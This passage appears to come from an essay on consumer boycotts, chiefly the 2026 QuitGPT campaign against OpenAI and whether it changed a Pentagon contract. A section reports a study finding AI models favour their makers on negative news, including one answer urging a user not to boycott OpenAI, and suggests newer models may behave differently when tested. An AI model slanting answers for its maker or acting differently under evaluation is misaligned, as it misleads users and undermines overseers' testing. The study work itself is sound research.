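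In July 2020, civil rights groups tried to reduce Facebook's revenue directly by asking advertisers to leave. More than 1,000 companies, including Unilever and Starbucks, paused their advertising over hate speech on the platform. Zuckerberg told employees that the advertisers would be back "soon enough". Facebook had more than eight million other advertisers, many of them small businesses, and its revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier.

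That year Facebook began to label some politicians' posts that broke its rules, promised to hire a civil rights executive and banned Holocaust denial. The advertisers may have sped up these decisions, though Facebook's own civil rights auditors and many of its staff were also pressing for stricter rules. Meta undid some of the gains in January 2025, when it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech.

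WhatsApp, which Facebook also owned, told its users in January 2021 to accept a new privacy policy by 8 February or lose access. Many wrongly thought the policy would let Facebook read their private messages. Weekly downloads of Signal, a rival messaging app, rose from about 250,000 to nearly nine million. WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May and later dropped its threat to cut off people who did not accept, but it kept the policy.

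People could install Signal without deleting WhatsApp, and most still needed WhatsApp to reach relatives and colleagues. WhatsApp had about two billion users before the episode and more than three billion by 2025. Signal kept many of its new users but remained far smaller. India's competition authority began investigating the policy in March 2021 and fined Meta about $25 million over it in 2024.

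### The QuitGPT campaign

A loose group of activists launched QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, in January 2026 over political donations. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. The activists also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. By February, the organisers said more than 17,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions.

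The campaign grew much larger because of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology, and Hegseth said he was designating it a "supply-chain risk", a label normally used for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

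Hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would supply the Pentagon's classified network and said the agreement contained the same limits Anthropic had wanted. Many users did not believe him and accused OpenAI of taking advantage of a rival it had publicly supported. A Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT gained 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

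#### How many people left

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from the measurement firm Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. The average daily change over the previous month had been 9%.

Many news reports describe the second figure incorrectly. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*, for example, calls it an "average daily churn of 9 per cent". If 9% of users had been leaving every day, ChatGPT would have lost half of them in just over a week. Lee does not say how many people deleted the app, and readers can't work out the number from the 295% alone.

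The number of Americans using the app each day changed far less. It fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but was only 2% lower than the previous week. Worldwide, daily use rose by 3% on Monday. Deleting an app doesn't close the account or end a subscription, so some people who deleted it may have kept using the website.

Claude rose from 124th in Apple's American app rankings on 28 January to first on 28 February. On 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But Lee notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

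QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million pledges by 5 March, and 2.5 million soon afterwards. The larger figure equalled less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users at the time. That share slightly understates the campaign, because paying customers matter more to revenue, and Alberto puts their number at roughly 50 million. If everyone who made a pledge had cancelled a $20 subscription, OpenAI would have lost one paying customer in 20 and about $600 million a year, or 2% of its revenue target.

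Far fewer people seem to have cancelled than joined the campaign. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the technology whistleblower charity Psst.org, the organisers said that 4.5 million people had joined through the petition and social media. They estimated that the campaign had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, which would have cost OpenAI around $48 million a year at $20 a month. Psst.org had not verified these figures. The organisers also put the rise in uninstalls at almost 600%, about twice Sensor Tower's figure for the Saturday.

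### Whether the boycott changed the Pentagon contract

On Monday 2 March, OpenAI said it was changing the deal it had announced three days earlier. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out both versions. The original prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Under the new text, the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI added that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement.

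Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) explains that the surveillance protections in the first version of the contract left out location records, browsing histories and financial information that the government could buy from data brokers. Altman had approached Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to rework the contract.

QuitGPT's organisers treat the episode as evidence that public pressure works. The timing fits that explanation, but it fits others equally well, because users, employees, journalists and lawyers all criticised the deal over the same weekend.

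Lost revenue is the least likely explanation. A person who cancels a monthly subscription usually keeps it until the end of the month they have paid for, so OpenAI would have lost hardly any money by Monday. The company could have feared larger losses later, but the early fall in use was small.

Employees had more influence over OpenAI than any individual customer did. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reports that many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. One research scientist, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote in a public post that the Pentagon deal was not "worth it", and the post drew nearly 500,000 views. Altman announced the new terms in a message to staff, which said the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". TechRadar reports that another OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, said it had become clear over the weekend that the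 first version left legitimate questions unanswered about new kinds of legal surveillance.

The amendment's content also suggests that staff and experts mattered more than the boycott. It addressed a legal gap that specialists had identified, but not Brockman's donations, which had prompted QuitGPT, or the immigration agency's use of OpenAI's technology.

On the other hand, users were leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, which had held out for stricter terms. Anthropic had reportedly sought protection against the use of bought data, and its talks with the Pentagon broke down partly over that. OpenAI added a similar protection, which gave wavering customers less reason to switch. The Decoder credits both employees' criticism and users' cancellations with getting OpenAI's attention.

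The Pentagon also had to agree, and it had little reason to refuse, since by its own account it was giving up nothing. An official told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance.

The boycott therefore probably helped, mainly by turning a dispute about contract terms into front-page news. There is little sign that it would have been enough on its own, and the staff and the lawyers might well have succeeded without it. Researchers would need OpenAI's internal messages from that weekend to be more certain.

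#### What the amendment left out

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance terms a significant improvement, but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons. The original weapons clause remained. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it prohibits only what those rules prohibit. OpenAI says the contract locks in the rules as they stood when it was signed. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, while the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud.

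Lawyers also worried about the word "intentionally". American intelligence agencies have long collected some Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, then searched those messages without treating this as intentional surveillance of Americans. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, thought the wording left a loophole the government could "drive a truck through". OpenAI published only extracts of the contract, so outsiders could not check whether other clauses weakened the new ones. The Intercept (2026) found that the company's muddled explanations had only raised more questions about what it would do for the government.

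QuitGPT's demands went much further than the amendment. In *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers said they would continue until OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump and the technology industry's super PACs, and until the company refused all lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Brockman was still among the largest donors to Leading the Future in the 2026 elections.

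### ChatGPT after the boycott

ChatGPT was losing market share before the Pentagon deal. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported the decline in early February. Digiday's *How Anthropic's Pentagon refusal is paying off* cites estimates by the analytics firm Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps in the United States fell from 57% to 42% between August 2025 and February 2026. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, gained 12 percentage points over the same period.

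The decline continued, and at the end of May ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market, Gemini had 27.7% and Claude had 10.3%, according to Sensor Tower figures in Nolan (2026). These figures cover a different market from Apptopia's, so they do not show a recovery since February. Gemini remained a much larger competitor to ChatGPT than Claude, which users had switched to in protest.

The number of people using ChatGPT grew anyway. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that it had close to a billion weekly users in late July. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, but it missed that target before QuitGPT existed. In the autumn ChatGPT gained another 200 million users in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). A boycott can slow a product's growth without reversing it, but with growth this large, QuitGPT is unlikely to have had a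 large lasting effect.

Payments are a better guide to what committed users did. TechCrunch's *Claude subscriptions are rising* describes an analysis of card transactions by about 28 million American consumers. In that data, Claude gained paying subscribers in record numbers in early 2026, with an especially sharp rise between late January and 26 February. Most of that rise came before OpenAI's deal. The press was covering Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon during those weeks, but Anthropic had also released new tools and run Super Bowl commercials that mocked advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI was still adding paying subscribers quickly.

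Claude's gains lasted, whereas Goya's extra customers disappeared within weeks. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that by mid-May, Claude's paying customers and consumer revenue had risen by roughly 75% since January, and that growth had continued after a spike in sign-ups in March. People who tried Claude in protest may have stayed because they liked it.

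YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribed to it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. Of those who had paid for both, about a quarter had kept only Claude and 5% had kept only ChatGPT. People who already used both services could leave ChatGPT easily.

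About a fifth of the first group had therefore stopped paying during the half-year that included the boycott. That could be a normal rate, since people cancel for many reasons. YipitData gives no figures for an earlier period, so there is no way to tell from these numbers how many subscribers QuitGPT persuaded to leave. The method may also miss some cancellations.

Anthropic's reputation also improved. The research firm Pulsar scored how positively people were discussing each company, out of 100. Anthropic rose from 61.2 to 63.9 after the dispute, while OpenAI fell from 55.5 to 49.3. But Digiday points out that in the same week Anthropic had weakened its safety commitments by dropping a firm pledge to pause training if it could not guarantee that a more powerful model was safe. Users rewarded Anthropic for its public stand in the dispute, and few of them had heard about the dropped pledge.

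Boycotts are poorly suited to improving safety. Customers can react to a donation or a military contract because newspapers report it, but they are much less likely to notice that a company has shortened its tests of a new model. Switching to a rival also does not help if the rival has done the same.

### AI systems that play down their makers' controversies

Someone thinking of leaving ChatGPT may ask ChatGPT about it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, published in September 2026, Finke and Casper tested whether AI models are kinder to the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies a total of 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 kinds of question, such as whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was.

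Finke and Casper measured how much more favourable a company's models were about stories involving their maker than expected, given how those models treated other companies' stories and how other models treated the same stories. A simple comparison of scores would be misleading because some models are more positive about everything and some stories are worse than others. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that the models completely praised their maker and completely condemned all the other companies.

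| Company | Favouritism |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | None found |

The effect for OpenAI was statistically clear but small, about a seventh of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Individual answers could be much more one-sided. In one, GPT-5.5 responded to a blog post about errors in an OpenAI model by advising the user not to boycott the company or use it less. Finke and Casper chose that answer because it was unusually favourable.

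The study does not establish why the models behave this way. Companies might have trained the models to protect the companies' reputations, or the behaviour might be a side effect of the text the models learned from. The newest models from all four companies showed the least favouritism. This could mean the problem is fading, or that newer models are better at recognising a test and behave differently during one.

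Finke and Casper did not test whether these answers change anyone's mind, so the danger to boycotts is still hypothetical. It would be greatest for a campaign that depends on people looking into a complaint themselves, because a small bias could affect millions of conversations. But users can easily avoid the problem by asking a rival company's model about OpenAI, and many already have a rival's app installed.

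### One customer, a campaign and a law

One person who quietly stops using a chatbot will almost certainly not change what its maker does. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue will not notice the loss of $20 a month, and it cannot tell why the person left.

Some philosophers think this dismisses individual action too quickly. Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that even a tiny chance of changing an outcome can justify acting if the outcome matters enough. Suppose a company would drop a harmful feature after losing some number of subscribers between one and a million, with each number equally likely. If fewer than a million have left, the next departure has at least a one-in-a-million chance of making the company drop the feature. If dropping it were worth $200 million to the public, that departure would be worth at least $200 on average.

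Mark Budolfson has objected that real businesses have too much slack for this reasoning to work. A company gains and loses thousands of customers every day, so one more departure may be far less likely to affect its decisions than the simple calculation suggests. Even if Kagan is right, nearly all of the $200 goes to other people. This collective action problem explains why few people leave on their own for the sake of everyone else.

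An organised campaign can do considerably more. #DeleteUber led Kalanick to leave a presidential council within five days, the backlash against WhatsApp's policy led the company to postpone a deadline, and QuitGPT probably contributed to a better contract. Chatbot companies may be more vulnerable to such campaigns than social networks are, because their users can switch without losing touch with anyone.

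Still, the companies could make each of these concessions quickly and at little expense, and WhatsApp's left the disputed policy in place. A campaign against one company also does not restrain its competitors. None of the campaigns got a company to accept regular inspections by outsiders, which many proposed AI safety rules would require. The fifth premise is therefore close to certain for people acting alone, and well supported for boycotts not backed by law.

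Campaigns can also lead to rules, so people don't always have to choose between leaving a product and regulating it. The boycott of Nestlé began in 1977 over its marketing of baby formula in poor countries. In 1981 the World Health Assembly adopted an international code for marketing these products, and many governments later wrote at least part of it into law. Nestlé agreed to follow the code in 1984. Campaigners resumed the boycott in 1988 because they thought the company was breaking its promise, and they could now judge it against a published standard.

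Even the most famous American boycott succeeded only with the help of a court. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, refused to ride the city's segregated buses for 381 days from December 1955. They had been most of the passengers, so the bus company lost a large part of its income, and in April 1956 it tried to stop enforcing segregation. The city went to court to make it continue. The buses were integrated in December 1956, after the Supreme Court ruled the segregation laws unconstitutional.
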